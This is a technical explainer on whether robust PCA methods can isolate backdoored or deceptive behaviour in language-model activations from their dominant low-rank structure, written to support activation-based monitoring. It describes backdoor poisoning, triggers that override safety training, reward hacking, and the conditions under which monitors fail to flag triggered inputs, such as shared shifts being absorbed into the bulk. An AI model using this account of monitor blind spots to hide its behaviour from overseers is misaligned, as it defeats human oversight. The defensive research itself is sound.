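# Can rare dangerous behaviours in a model's activations be separated from its dominant low-rank structure?

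## What would it mean to separate rare behaviour from ordinary activations?

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next, until the last layer produces an output such as a label for an image or the next word of a text. An activation monitor uses some of these intermediate numbers to try to detect whether the network is doing something its users would not want. Many monitors assume that ordinary inputs produce activations that vary mainly in a few directions, and that an input that triggers dangerous behaviour moves them in other directions. Robust principal component analysis (robust PCA), a family of statistical methods for splitting a table of data into a regular part and a few large exceptions, formalises this assumption and provides conditions under which only one such split is possible.

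Activations matter more now that models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source of evidence. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can simply read it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes pre-release tests that also indicate that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count internal activations among five sources of evidence about a model, alongside its behaviour and its written reasoning, but they expect the foundations of current oversight to erode unless developers act.

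*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats on the measure that grades it. Goodfire reads the signal with probes, which are small classifiers usually trained on labelled activations. A defender with no examples of the behaviour cannot train a probe on it directly, and has to hope that it looks unusual in the activations.

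### Backdoors and deception

The cleanest test case is a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in an image classifier by adding mislabelled pictures to its training set. In one case the trigger was a single grey pixel near the corner of a picture of a plane, and the false label was "bird". With as few as 250 poisoned pictures, 5% of those carrying the chosen label, the classifier misclassified close to 90% of triggered test images. Its accuracy on untouched images stayed at 92–93%, the same as for a classifier trained on clean data, so testing on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor.

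In language models, the trigger is usually a string of text. The standard case in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) is a string that overrides a model's safety training, so that the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers also study harmless behaviours as stand-ins. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed trigger sequences make a model continue an English prompt in French or German.

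Deception is harder to define. The term covers cases in which a model's output misleads a user about something the model has represented correctly, and there may be no fixed trigger. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguish backdoor detection, which typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input, from anomaly detection, which makes no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises. Their test models are an intermediate case. The models answer correctly when one kind of name appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when another kind does, which the researchers distinguish from intentional deception. Backdoors are popular with researchers largely because whoever planted the trigger knows which inputs contain it. Since deception may have no such trigger, success at detecting backdoors is only indirect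 evidence about detecting deception.

### A small activation matrix

An activation matrix is a table with one row per input (or per token, the word-sized unit of text a language model processes) and one column per coordinate of a chosen layer. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The invented table below has three coordinates and six inputs, the last of which contains a trigger.

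| Input | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| B | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| F (trigger) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Subtracting the column averages, which are 0, 0 and 1, centres the table. The covariance of two coordinates is the average over the rows of the product of their centred values, and a coordinate's covariance with itself is its variance. Coordinates 1 and 2 each have variance 40/6, about 6.7, and their covariance is the same because they are equal in every row. Coordinate 3 has variance 34/6, about 5.7, and its covariance with each of the others is 0.

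Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the centred rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In this table, the first direction combines coordinates 1 and 2 equally, and the second is coordinate 3. Each direction has a singular value, which is the square root of the sum of the rows' squared positions along it. The singular values here are √80 ≈ 8.9, √34 ≈ 5.8 and zero. The variance along a direction is its singular value squared, divided by the number of rows. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, and the rows of a low-rank matrix are all combinations of a few fixed directions.

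Without F, the singular values would be 8.9, 2 and 0. The first direction alone accounts for 80 of the 84 units of squared variation among the five ordinary inputs. Their bulk subspace, the span of the few directions that account for most ordinary variation, is therefore a single line. Adding F leaves the first singular value unchanged and nearly triples the second. The squared positions of A to F along the second direction are 0, 4, 1, 4, 0 and 25, so F is easy to pick out. Along the first direction they are 32, 8, 0, 8, 32 and 0, so a detector that used only that direction would flag A and E but not F.

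If F's last entry rises from 6 to 12, the sum for coordinate 3 becomes 124, more than 80, so this one extreme row makes coordinate 3 the leading direction. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (Candès, Li and colleagues, 2009) starts from the problem that a single grossly corrupted entry can put PCA's estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. This sensitivity is a nuisance for a statistician who wants the bulk subspace, but it can help a defender who is looking for F.

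Something similar happens in real classifiers. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned pictures of planes to the pictures labelled "bird", the largest singular value of the activations rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The mean activation, which had a length of about 79, moved by only 6.2.

Robust PCA would write the small table as a sum of three parts. The low-rank part contains rows A to E with their third coordinates set to zero. The row-sparse part is zero everywhere except in row F. A small remainder contains the stray 1s and −1s. This sum is hard to find because we don't know in advance which row is F, how many such rows there are, or which line the others lie near.

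### Three meanings of "sparse"

The literature on this problem uses "sparse" for different things, and a theorem about one of them may say nothing about another.

Candès and colleagues treat the sparse part as a scattering of corrupted *entries*. In their surveillance video example, each frame is one data point. The still background is the low-rank part, and people walking through it change a small share of the pixels in each frame, so most of each data point is uncorrupted.

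Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, deal with whole anomalous inputs. They assume that most points lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but a few can lie anywhere, and every coordinate of those few may be wrong. They store points as columns, so their column-sparse matrix corresponds to the row-sparse part of an activation matrix. They state that methods built for scattered corrupted entries fail when the corruption fills entire points.

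In interpretability research "sparse" describes a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give as examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". They write an activation vector as a sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength on the given input. The features are sparse when each fᵢ is nonzero with only a small probability. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, is an attempt to recover such a list from activations alone.

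A backdoor is usually sparse in both the second and third senses. Suppose the trigger switches on a feature with direction w, and let f be the column whose entry fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on input i. The backdoor then adds fᵢw to row i of the activation matrix. In the small table, f is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6) and w is (0, 0, 1). Because few inputs contain the trigger, f is mostly zeros, so the feature is rarely active and the matrix that the backdoor adds is nonzero in only a few rows.

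It is usually not sparse in the first sense. It looks sparse in the small table, where F is nonzero in only one coordinate, because of how the axes were chosen. If we rotate the axes so that w points equally along all three, F becomes roughly (3.5, 3.5, 3.5), while all distances and singular values stay the same. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why the axes are often arbitrary. In a language model's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, the architecture does not favour any set of coordinates. If we transform the activations and adjust the weights to match, the network computes the same thing. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with coordinates but does not guarantee it.

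A backdoor may, however, use more than one direction. *LLM Forensics* found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the residual stream and tracking the output language later on. If rows stand for tokens, one triggered prompt may alter a long run of rows. Rarity depends on the sample as well as the backdoor. If a researcher collects equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, the behaviour will not be sparse in the resulting matrix.

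A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector w has rank one. A backdoor that shifts the activations of every triggered input in the same direction is therefore low-rank, so a matrix can be both low-rank and row-sparse. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. This fails in an extreme case given by Xu and colleagues, where the matrix has a single nonzero data point and fits either description. The recovery theorems need extra conditions to rule out such cases.

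### What the defender has to work with

Detection results are hard to compare because defenders start from different positions.

Someone screening a training set has all the data at once, including the poisoned examples, and wants to remove those examples before training the final model. Tran and colleagues work in this setting. They have a label for every image, though some labels are false, and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, but no images they know to be clean. The labels make poisoned examples easier to find because they let the defender examine each class separately, and a plane labelled "bird" stands out much more among birds than among images from all ten classes.

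Flagging inputs in use means judging each one as it reaches a deployed model. The detector usually relies on a trusted set, a sample of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and measures how far each new activation departs from the activations in that set. Johnston and colleagues distinguish an online version, in which the detector learns from the trusted set alone, from an offline version that adds a batch of unlabelled inputs, some of them anomalous. They treat the online version as harder and high-stakes because it has to catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. Defenders may not have a trusted set in practice, but it is commonly assumed that they do. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that activation-based defences often need labelled or trusted data for calibration.

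An auditor examines a finished model, often before release, and may have neither the training data nor a single triggered input. The auditor may still have the base model, which was trained further (fine-tuned) to produce the finished one. Zhong and Raghunathan compare the two models' weights without using any fine-tuning data. Other comparisons require more information. The method in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and its backdoored counterpart on identical triggered prompts and selects the sparse autoencoder features that change most. This can show where a known backdoor is, but it requires the trigger, which is what an auditor would most like to find.

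### Three outcomes, and how to score them

The shift, written Δ, is the mean activation of anomalous inputs minus that of ordinary ones. In the small table, Δ is (0, 0, 6) and ordinary inputs stay between −1 and 1 in the third coordinate, so the anomalous behaviour stands out there.

If F were (0, 0, 1) instead, it would depart from the bulk line only as far as A and E do, so the behaviour would be **too weak to see** against ordinary variation. If F were (3, 3, 0), it would fall on the bulk line, between D and E. The behaviour would then **lie inside the bulk subspace**, and removing the low-rank part would remove F too. Xu and colleagues list this among the cases that their problem cannot resolve and assume it does not occur. An input on the line can still be detected if it is far enough from the ordinary inputs. For example, (12, 12, 0) is far beyond all of them, so a detector that measures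 distance from the ordinary mean would flag it, but one that measures only departures from the subspace would not.

How weak a behaviour's signal appears depends on the sample and the method as well as on the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan ran PCA on activations from a backdoored language model. With the same model and trigger, PCA separated triggered prompts from clean ones when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. Ten prompts added too little variation for PCA to find the right direction. A direction taken from the model's weights separated the prompts cleanly, so the signal was in the activations and PCA had missed it.

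Most detectors give each input a score, and two measures describe how good the scores are. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random anomalous input scores above a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the original table, squared position along the second direction has an AUROC of 1, because F scores above all five ordinary inputs. The AUROC along the first direction is 0.1, because F ties with C and scores below the other four.

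The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector flags at a chosen threshold. For rare behaviour, it often matters more than AUROC. If one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, a false positive rate of 1% means about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. This can happen even when the AUROC is high. A detector that ranks every anomalous input above 99% of ordinary inputs and below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99, but it cannot catch any anomalous input without also flagging that 1%.

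Scores from balanced test sets can mislead for the same reason. Zhong and Raghunathan cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. The results are F1 scores, which drop with both missed cases and false alarms. When positive examples went from half of the data to 1%, F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for PCA.

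## When can a low-rank part and a sparse part be recovered exactly?

Splitting a matrix M into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S has no single right answer without further assumptions about L and S. Candès and colleagues show this with a matrix that has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. It has rank one and a single nonzero entry, so the whole matrix could be either L or S, with the other part equal to zero.

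Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues (2009), in *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition*, describe two ways the split can fail. L may itself be sparse, as when it has only one nonzero entry, or S may have low rank. For example, if S is nonzero in only one column and cancels that column of L, the sum has a column of zeros, and L's original column can't be recovered from it. Recovery theorems therefore require L to be spread out and the nonzero entries of S to be scattered.

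Some matrices have no best split into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S. In *Matrix rigidity and the ill-posedness of Robust PCA and matrix completion*, Tanner, Thompson and Vary (2018) construct sequences of matrices that each have a low-rank-plus-sparse split but approach a matrix that has none. An algorithm can approximate that limiting matrix ever more closely only by letting L and S grow without bound while they nearly cancel. Tanner and colleagues saw this divergence in a wide range of algorithms.

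### Principal Component Pursuit

Candès and colleagues choose the split that minimises

‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖\* is the sum of the singular values of L, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S. They replace the rank of L and the number of nonzero entries of S, which are intractable to minimise directly. The weight λ is 1/√n, where n is the larger dimension of the matrix, so the user doesn't have to tune it. The method is called Principal Component Pursuit.

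For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, λ is 1/64. The one-entry matrix adds 1 to the sum being minimized if it is placed in the low-rank part and 1/64 if it is placed in the sparse part, so it goes in the sparse part at the minimum. A matrix filled with 1s has one nonzero singular value, 4,096, and about 16.8 million entries. It adds 4,096 as a low-rank part and 262,144 as a sparse part, so it goes in the low-rank part.

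The requirement that L be spread out is called incoherence. Suppose an activation matrix has n₁ inputs and n₂ coordinates, and its low-rank part has rank r and singular value decomposition L = UΣVᵀ. U has one row per input, V has one row per coordinate, and both have r columns. The squared length of an input's row in U is called its leverage. It measures how far the low-rank part depends on that input. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to r, so their average is r/n₁. The incoherence conditions with parameter μ are:

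- no row of U has squared length above μr/n₁;
- no row of V has squared length above μr/n₂;
- no entry of UVᵀ exceeds √(μr/(n₁n₂)) in absolute value.

If all inputs have equal leverage, the condition on U holds with μ = 1, the smallest possible value. If one direction of L comes from a single input, that input has leverage 1 and μ is at least n₁/r. In the small table of the previous section, the bulk line gives inputs A to E leverages of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The largest leverage is twice the average of 0.2, so μ for the inputs is 2.

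The main theorem of Candès and colleagues covers an n × n matrix L that meets these conditions, plus a matrix S whose m nonzero entries occupy positions chosen uniformly at random. Principal Component Pursuit then returns exactly L and S, with probability at least 1 − cn⁻¹⁰, as long as

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ n / (μ (log n)²) and m ≤ ρₛ n².

Here c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are fixed positive constants. The corrupted entries can have any magnitude and sign, and they can make up a constant fraction of the matrix no matter how large it is.

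The theorem does not give values for ρᵣ and ρₛ, so it is hard to apply to a particular model. For n = 4096, n/(log n)² is about 59, so the theorem covers rank 40 only if ρᵣ/μ is at least 0.68. Collecting more inputs does not help, because for a rectangular matrix the smaller dimension replaces n in the numerator and the larger one replaces it inside the logarithm. With 100,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, the value falls from 59 to 31.

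The proof shows that every other split costs more. Any other split has the form L + H and S − H for some nonzero matrix H. To rule these out, Candès and colleagues construct a dual certificate, a matrix Q that acts as a witness that the true split is cheapest. Q has to meet two sets of requirements at once:

- Let T be the set of matrices whose rows or columns are combinations of those of L. Within T, Q must equal UVᵀ, and the part of Q at right angles to T must have no singular value as large as 1.
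- At each corrupted position, Q must equal λ times the sign of the corrupted entry. At every other position, it must be smaller than λ in absolute value.

If such a Q exists, moving H from S to L increases the objective unless H belongs to T and is zero outside the corrupted positions. When L is incoherent and the errors are scattered, only the zero matrix meets both conditions, so the true split is the unique minimizer.

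Most of the proof consists of building Q. Candès and colleagues adapt David Gross's "golfing scheme", which starts from the zero matrix and divides the uncorrupted positions into random batches. Each step uses one batch to reduce the remaining difference from UVᵀ. A separate least-squares step then handles the signs at the corrupted positions, where the proof allows a small mismatch. The golfing steps need random positions because each batch has to be a representative sample of the whole matrix. For example, a row with no uncorrupted entries would never be corrected.

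### Corrupted entries in fixed positions

Chandrasekaran and colleagues do without randomness. They use two quantities:

- ξ(L) is the largest entry that a matrix in T can have if its largest singular value is at most 1. It is small when L is spread out.
- μ(S), which is unrelated to the incoherence parameter, is the largest singular value that a matrix can have if it is zero outside the corrupted positions and no entry exceeds 1. It is small when the corrupted positions are scattered.

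For any nonzero matrix X, ξ(X) × μ(X) is at least 1. This is called an uncertainty principle because it means that no matrix can be both very sparse and very spread out. The product is exactly 1 for a matrix with one nonzero entry. When L and S are different matrices, ξ(L) × μ(S) can be much smaller. If ξ(L) × μ(S) is below 1, T and the set of matrices supported on the corrupted positions share only the zero matrix. If it is below 1/6, a program of the same form as Principal Component Pursuit recovers L and S exactly for a suitable λ.

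Candès and colleagues restate a corollary in terms of incoherence. For an n × n matrix, recovery is certain if

(largest number of corrupted entries in any column) × √(μr/n) < 1/12.

The original version also counts corrupted entries in rows. For a 4096 × 4096 activation matrix whose low-rank part has rank 40, the square root is √(40/4096) ≈ 0.099 even with μ = 1. The number of corrupted entries per column must then be below 0.083/0.099 ≈ 0.84, so the guarantee allows no corrupted entries. It allows even one per column only when the rank is 28 or less.

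This is a sufficient condition, so failing it does not prove that recovery fails. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2018), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, prove a sufficient condition that allows more corrupted entries, up to a number proportional to n/r in each row and column. In the same example, if all entries of U and V are equal in magnitude, their constants allow six corrupted entries in each row and column. They estimate that doing without randomness assumptions reduces the number of corrupted entries allowed by roughly a factor of r.

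### Why a whole anomalous row does not fit

A backdoor trigger usually changes most or all coordinates of an input's activations. This breaks the assumptions of the theorems above, and better constants would not fix it. Suppose every entry of row i is corrupted. Adding any vector in the bulk subspace to row i of L and subtracting it from row i of S leaves their sum M unchanged. The rank of L does not increase, because the new row still lies in the bulk subspace, and S is still nonzero only where it was before. Infinitely many splits therefore fit equally well, and no method can recover row i of L.

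If each entry has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted, the chance that all 4,096 entries of a given row are corrupted is only 10⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶. The condition of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which requires the product of μ(S) and ξ(L) to be below 1/6, excludes a fully corrupted row at any rank. In an n × n matrix, one such row makes μ(S) equal to √n, and ξ(L) is at least √(r/n), where r is the rank of L. Their product is therefore at least √r, which is about 6.3 at rank 40.

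Recent work on scattered errors still makes similar assumptions. *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA* (2026) assumes incoherence and random positions. *Conformalized Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) assumes incoherence and a limit on the fraction of corrupted entries in each row and column.

Principal Component Pursuit also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two triggered inputs have identical activations of length 64 in a 4096 × 4096 matrix, and all other inputs vary only at right angles to them. If the shared direction lies along one coordinate, each triggered row has a single nonzero entry of 64. Together, the two rows have a penalty of 2 as a sparse part and 64√2 ≈ 91 as a low-rank part, so the minimum does not place them in the low-rank part. If the axes are rotated so that the shared direction points equally along all 4,096 coordinates, each triggered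 row becomes 4,096 entries of 1. The distances between inputs and the low-rank penalty stay the same, but the sparse penalty rises to 128, so the intended split no longer minimizes the total penalty. The axes of a language model's residual stream are largely arbitrary, so a detector whose result depends on them is hard to justify there.

### Outlier Pursuit

Xu and colleagues ask for less. They want to recover the bulk subspace and the list of anomalous rows, but not the contents of L in those rows. Their method, Outlier Pursuit, minimises

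‖L‖\* + λ (sum of the lengths of the rows of C), subject to L + C = M,

where C is the row-sparse part. McCoy and Tropp proposed the same program at almost the same time, according to the review *Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), and called it Low-Leverage Decomposition.

Rotating the axes doesn't change the singular values of L or the lengths of the rows of C, so Outlier Pursuit flags the same rows in any coordinate system. For the same reason, it needs only the condition on inputs and no condition on V, which describes how L is spread over coordinates. If a fraction γ of the n inputs are anomalous, the condition on inputs is that every ordinary input must have leverage of at most μr/((1 − γ)n).

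Xu and colleagues prove that Outlier Pursuit recovers the bulk subspace exactly, and identifies every anomalous row that lies outside it, if

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr).

The result uses λ = 3/(7√(γn)). In practice, γ can be an upper limit on the share of anomalies, because replacing some anomalies with ordinary inputs never makes recovery fail. The anomalous rows can otherwise be anything, including rows an adversary has chosen.

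Suppose the bulk has rank r = 50 and μ = 1. The right-hand side is then 9/6050 ≈ 0.00149, so the theorem tolerates about 0.15% anomalies, or 148 inputs in 100,000. With μ = 2 the limit falls to about 0.07%, and with r = 500 and μ = 1 it is about 0.015%. In Tran and colleagues' work, 5% of the images with the chosen label were poisoned. The theorem covers that share only if μr is at most 1.4, so the bulk would need rank 1. Whether real activations have a low enough rank has to be measured, and the next section covers this.

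No method can do much better in the worst case. Xu and colleagues note that the problem has no unique answer once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), which is 1.96% for r = 50. For example, if the inputs form r + 1 equal groups, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, then any r of the groups span an r-dimensional subspace and the remaining group looks anomalous. This gives r + 1 equally good answers, all with μ = 1.

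The theorem also does not cover anomalies that lie inside the bulk subspace, such as row F at (3, 3, 0) in the small table. It therefore does not apply to a dangerous behaviour that only changes how strongly the model uses its ordinary directions.

L cannot be recovered in the anomalous rows, and the program's solution may have a different L there, so a dual certificate for the original L and C generally does not exist. Xu and colleagues first consider an "oracle" version of the problem with two extra constraints, that L lies in the true bulk subspace and that C is zero in every ordinary row. Its solution has the right subspace and flags no ordinary rows. They then construct a dual certificate for that solution, which shows that it is also optimal without the extra constraints. The constant 9/121 comes from the size of the correction terms in this construction. When the anomalies are orthogonal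 to the bulk and chosen adversarially, no corrections are needed, and the exact condition for success is γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 1/(μr). With μ = 1 this becomes γ ≤ 1/(r + 1), which matches the limit for any method.

*Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (Cherapanamjeri, Jain and Netrapalli, 2017) finds the anomalies by repeated PCA instead. Anomalous rows with small norm barely tilt the estimated subspace, so they can be detected by their distance from it. Those with large norm do tilt it, but their coordinates along the tilted directions are then unusually large. The two versions of row F in the previous section, with last entries of 6 and 12, illustrate these cases. The algorithm removes rows that fail either check, estimates the subspace again and repeats. It takes about as long as ordinary PCA, but the fraction of anomalous rows it provably tolerates is smaller, at 1/(128μr) in the notation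 used here, or 0.016% for r = 50 and μ = 1.

Recovery is possible with far more anomalies if they differ enough from one another. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2015) prove in *Exact Recoverability of Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit with Tight Recovery Bounds* that Outlier Pursuit can then handle a constant share of anomalous inputs, whereas earlier theory allowed a share proportional to 1/r. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues consider the requirement for "well-spread" outliers restrictive in practice.

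In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 400 points in 400 dimensions, Outlier Pursuit tolerated more anomalies when they were independent than when they were identical. When each anomaly was an independent random vector, the method succeeded with a bulk of rank 20 and 100 anomalies, which is 25% of the data and well above the worst-case limit of 1/21 (4.8%). When all the anomalies were copies of one random vector, it succeeded only while the rank times the fraction of anomalies (r × γ) stayed below a constant, as the theorem predicts. A backdoor that shifts every triggered input in the same direction is much closer to the identical case.

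### When triggered inputs share one shift

A backdoor that adds the same shift to the activations of every triggered input produces a matrix that is both low-rank and row-sparse, so it could be assigned to either part. This ambiguity remains even when the ordinary inputs have low-rank structure of their own.

The following calculation applies the definitions and the right-angle condition of Xu and colleagues to a simple model of a backdoor. It does not come from any of these papers. Suppose a fraction γ of n inputs contain a trigger. The ordinary inputs have a bulk of rank r with μ = 1, and all triggered rows equal the same vector, which is at right angles to the bulk.

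One description of this matrix treats the triggered rows as anomalies. Another treats them as part of the bulk, which then has rank r + 1 and no anomalies. In that second description, the new direction rests on only γn inputs. Each has an equal share of it, so each has leverage 1/(γn). The average leverage over all inputs is (r + 1)/n. The new incoherence parameter is the ratio of the two:

μ = (1/(γn)) ÷ ((r + 1)/n) = 1/(γ(r + 1)).

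For γ = 0.1% and r = 50, this is 1/(0.001 × 51) ≈ 19.6. If triggered rows also contain ordinary bulk variation, as they would with real prompts, μ rises by only about 1.

Both descriptions add up to the same matrix, so we cannot choose between them from the data alone. The triggered rows count as anomalies only because we assume that μ is small, meaning that every ordinary direction is shared by many inputs.

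In Outlier Pursuit, λ determines this choice. Suppose n is 100,000, so that 100 inputs contain the trigger, and each triggered row has length ℓ. Those rows have one nonzero singular value, √100 × ℓ = 10ℓ, so they add 10ℓ to the objective if they are assigned to the bulk and 100λℓ if they are assigned to C. Assigning them to C therefore gives a lower objective when λ is below 0.1. If λ is too small, moving ordinary rows into C also lowers the objective. By the exact condition of Xu and colleagues, this starts when λ falls to √(50/99,900) ≈ 0.022.

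| | Triggered rows counted as anomalies | Triggered rows counted as bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the low-rank part | 50 | 51 |
| Number of anomalous rows | 100 | 0 |
| Incoherence parameter μ | 1 | 19.6 |
| Values of λ that give this answer | 0.022 to 0.1 | above 0.1 |

A defender sets λ by guessing the largest plausible number of anomalies. With a guess of 148, the most the theorem allows, the formula gives λ ≈ 0.035, and Outlier Pursuit flags all 100 triggered rows. With a guess of 10, it gives λ ≈ 0.136, and the method puts all 100 in the low-rank part. Underestimating how common a backdoor is in the sample can therefore make the method miss it completely. The length ℓ cancels out of the comparison, so in this noiseless model a stronger shift would not make the rows easier to detect.

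As triggered inputs become more common, μ falls for the description in which they are part of the bulk. It reaches 1 when their share γ is 1/(r + 1), the point at which Xu and colleagues show that the problem has no unique answer. Above that share, even assuming that μ is small gives no reason to call the triggered rows anomalous.

This calculation does not depend on what the rows mean. If 100 harmless prompts in an unusual language shared a direction of their own, they would have the same leverage, and Outlier Pursuit would flag them at the same values of λ. They would also violate the assumption that the ordinary bulk has small μ.

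### Adding noise

All of the exact results assume that ordinary rows lie perfectly in a low-dimensional subspace. The stray 1s and −1s in the small table already violate this assumption, and so do real activations. Versions of the theorems that allow for noise give much weaker guarantees.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, add a noise matrix of total size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) at most δ. They assume the same conditions as Candès and colleagues and relax the program so that L + S only has to come within δ of M. The combined error in L and S is then at most (8√5 n + √2)δ. This bound is proportional to δ, but for n = 4096 the multiplier is about 73,000, so the bound does not rule out losing a behaviour in the noise.

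For anomalous rows, Xu and colleagues' theorem for noisy data replaces the constant 9/121 with 9/1024. At r = 50 and μ = 1, this lowers the tolerated share of anomalies from 0.15% to 0.018%, or 17 inputs in 100,000. The error in L can be up to 10√n times the total noise, which is about 3,200 times for 100,000 inputs. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues bound the error in the bulk subspace by roughly 60√r times the total noise. This factor is 424 at rank 50 and does not grow with the number of inputs. Their sharper bound for Gaussian noise requires more inputs than the square of the number of coordinates, which means more than 16.7 million inputs for a layer with 4,096 coordinates.

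These bounds describe the worst case, and Outlier Pursuit did better in experiments. Xu and colleagues added five anomalies, each at a distance s from the bulk subspace, to a bulk of rank 5. They also added noise of length σ to every ordinary point, then ranked all the points by the size of their rows in C. The anomalies all ranked above the ordinary points as long as σ was at most 0.7s when the anomalies were random vectors, or 0.3s when they were identical. A shared shift therefore has to be more than twice as large, relative to the noise, as shifts in unrelated directions, whereas its size did not matter in the noiseless calculation.

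They also tried real data, with 220 handwritten 1s and 11 handwritten 7s from a standard collection of digits. The 1s do not lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, so no exact split exists, and they again looked for the largest rows of C. This picked out all eleven 7s, along with two 1s that were written differently from the other 1s.

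## Do real model activations satisfy the recovery conditions?

Real model activations mostly do not satisfy the recovery conditions. The theorems require that the bulk be low-rank, that many inputs share the ordinary directions, and that there be very little noise. In language models, activations fill most of the available dimensions, a few tokens can dominate the leading direction, and the bulk is not clearly separated from the noise. A detector may still work when these conditions fail, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

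### How many directions do activations use?

Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so an activation matrix with more rows than coordinates normally has full rank. Outlier Pursuit's theorem, applied strictly, is then not useful, because no row can lie outside a bulk that spans the whole space. Researchers instead use less strict counts of the directions that matter.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, use the effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them,

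pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ),

compute the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and take e^H. If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. For the five ordinary inputs in the small table, the singular values 8.9 and 2 give p = (0.82, 0.18) and an effective rank of about 1.6.

They measured the effective rank of activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. They collected 10 million activation vectors each from the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. The model adds attention outputs to the residual stream after gathering information from other tokens, and MLP outputs after processing each token separately. The effective rank was 2,506 for attention outputs, about 60% of the dimension, and 3,611 for the residual stream, close to 90%. It was also near 90% for MLP outputs.

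A second measurement supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues kept only the leading directions of the activations and measured how well the model still predicted text. To recover 99% of the performance lost by deleting the activations altogether, they had to keep 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

Effective rank varies by model and data. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the residual stream had an effective rank of 990, lower than the 1,122 of its attention outputs. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code. The dominant structure may therefore have a lower rank for a defender who monitors one narrow task than for one who monitors everything.

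For Outlier Pursuit, the share of anomalies γ has to satisfy γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr). Suppose we read the effective rank as r and generously set the incoherence parameter μ to 1. For the residual stream, the right-hand side is

9/(121 × 3,611) = 9/436,931 ≈ 0.0000206,

or about 2 anomalies in 100,000 rows. For attention outputs it is 9/(121 × 2,506) ≈ 0.0000297, or about 3. The table adds the stricter limit for noisy data, 9/(1024μr), and the worst-case limit for any method, 1/(r + 1).

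| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (of 4,096) | 2,506 | 3,611 |
| Anomalies allowed per 100,000 rows, no noise | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Anomalies allowed per 100,000 rows, with noise | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Worst-case limit for any method, per 100,000 rows | 40 | 28 |

Each row here is a token. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the noiseless theorem allows about 206 anomalous rows in the residual stream. A single triggered prompt that alters 200 tokens would use up nearly all of them.

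### Where does the bulk end?

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that the variances along successive directions follow a power law, in which the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−α) for some positive α. A defender could still declare a smaller bulk and treat everything else as noise, but under this power law the singular values have no sharp drop that would provide a natural cutoff.

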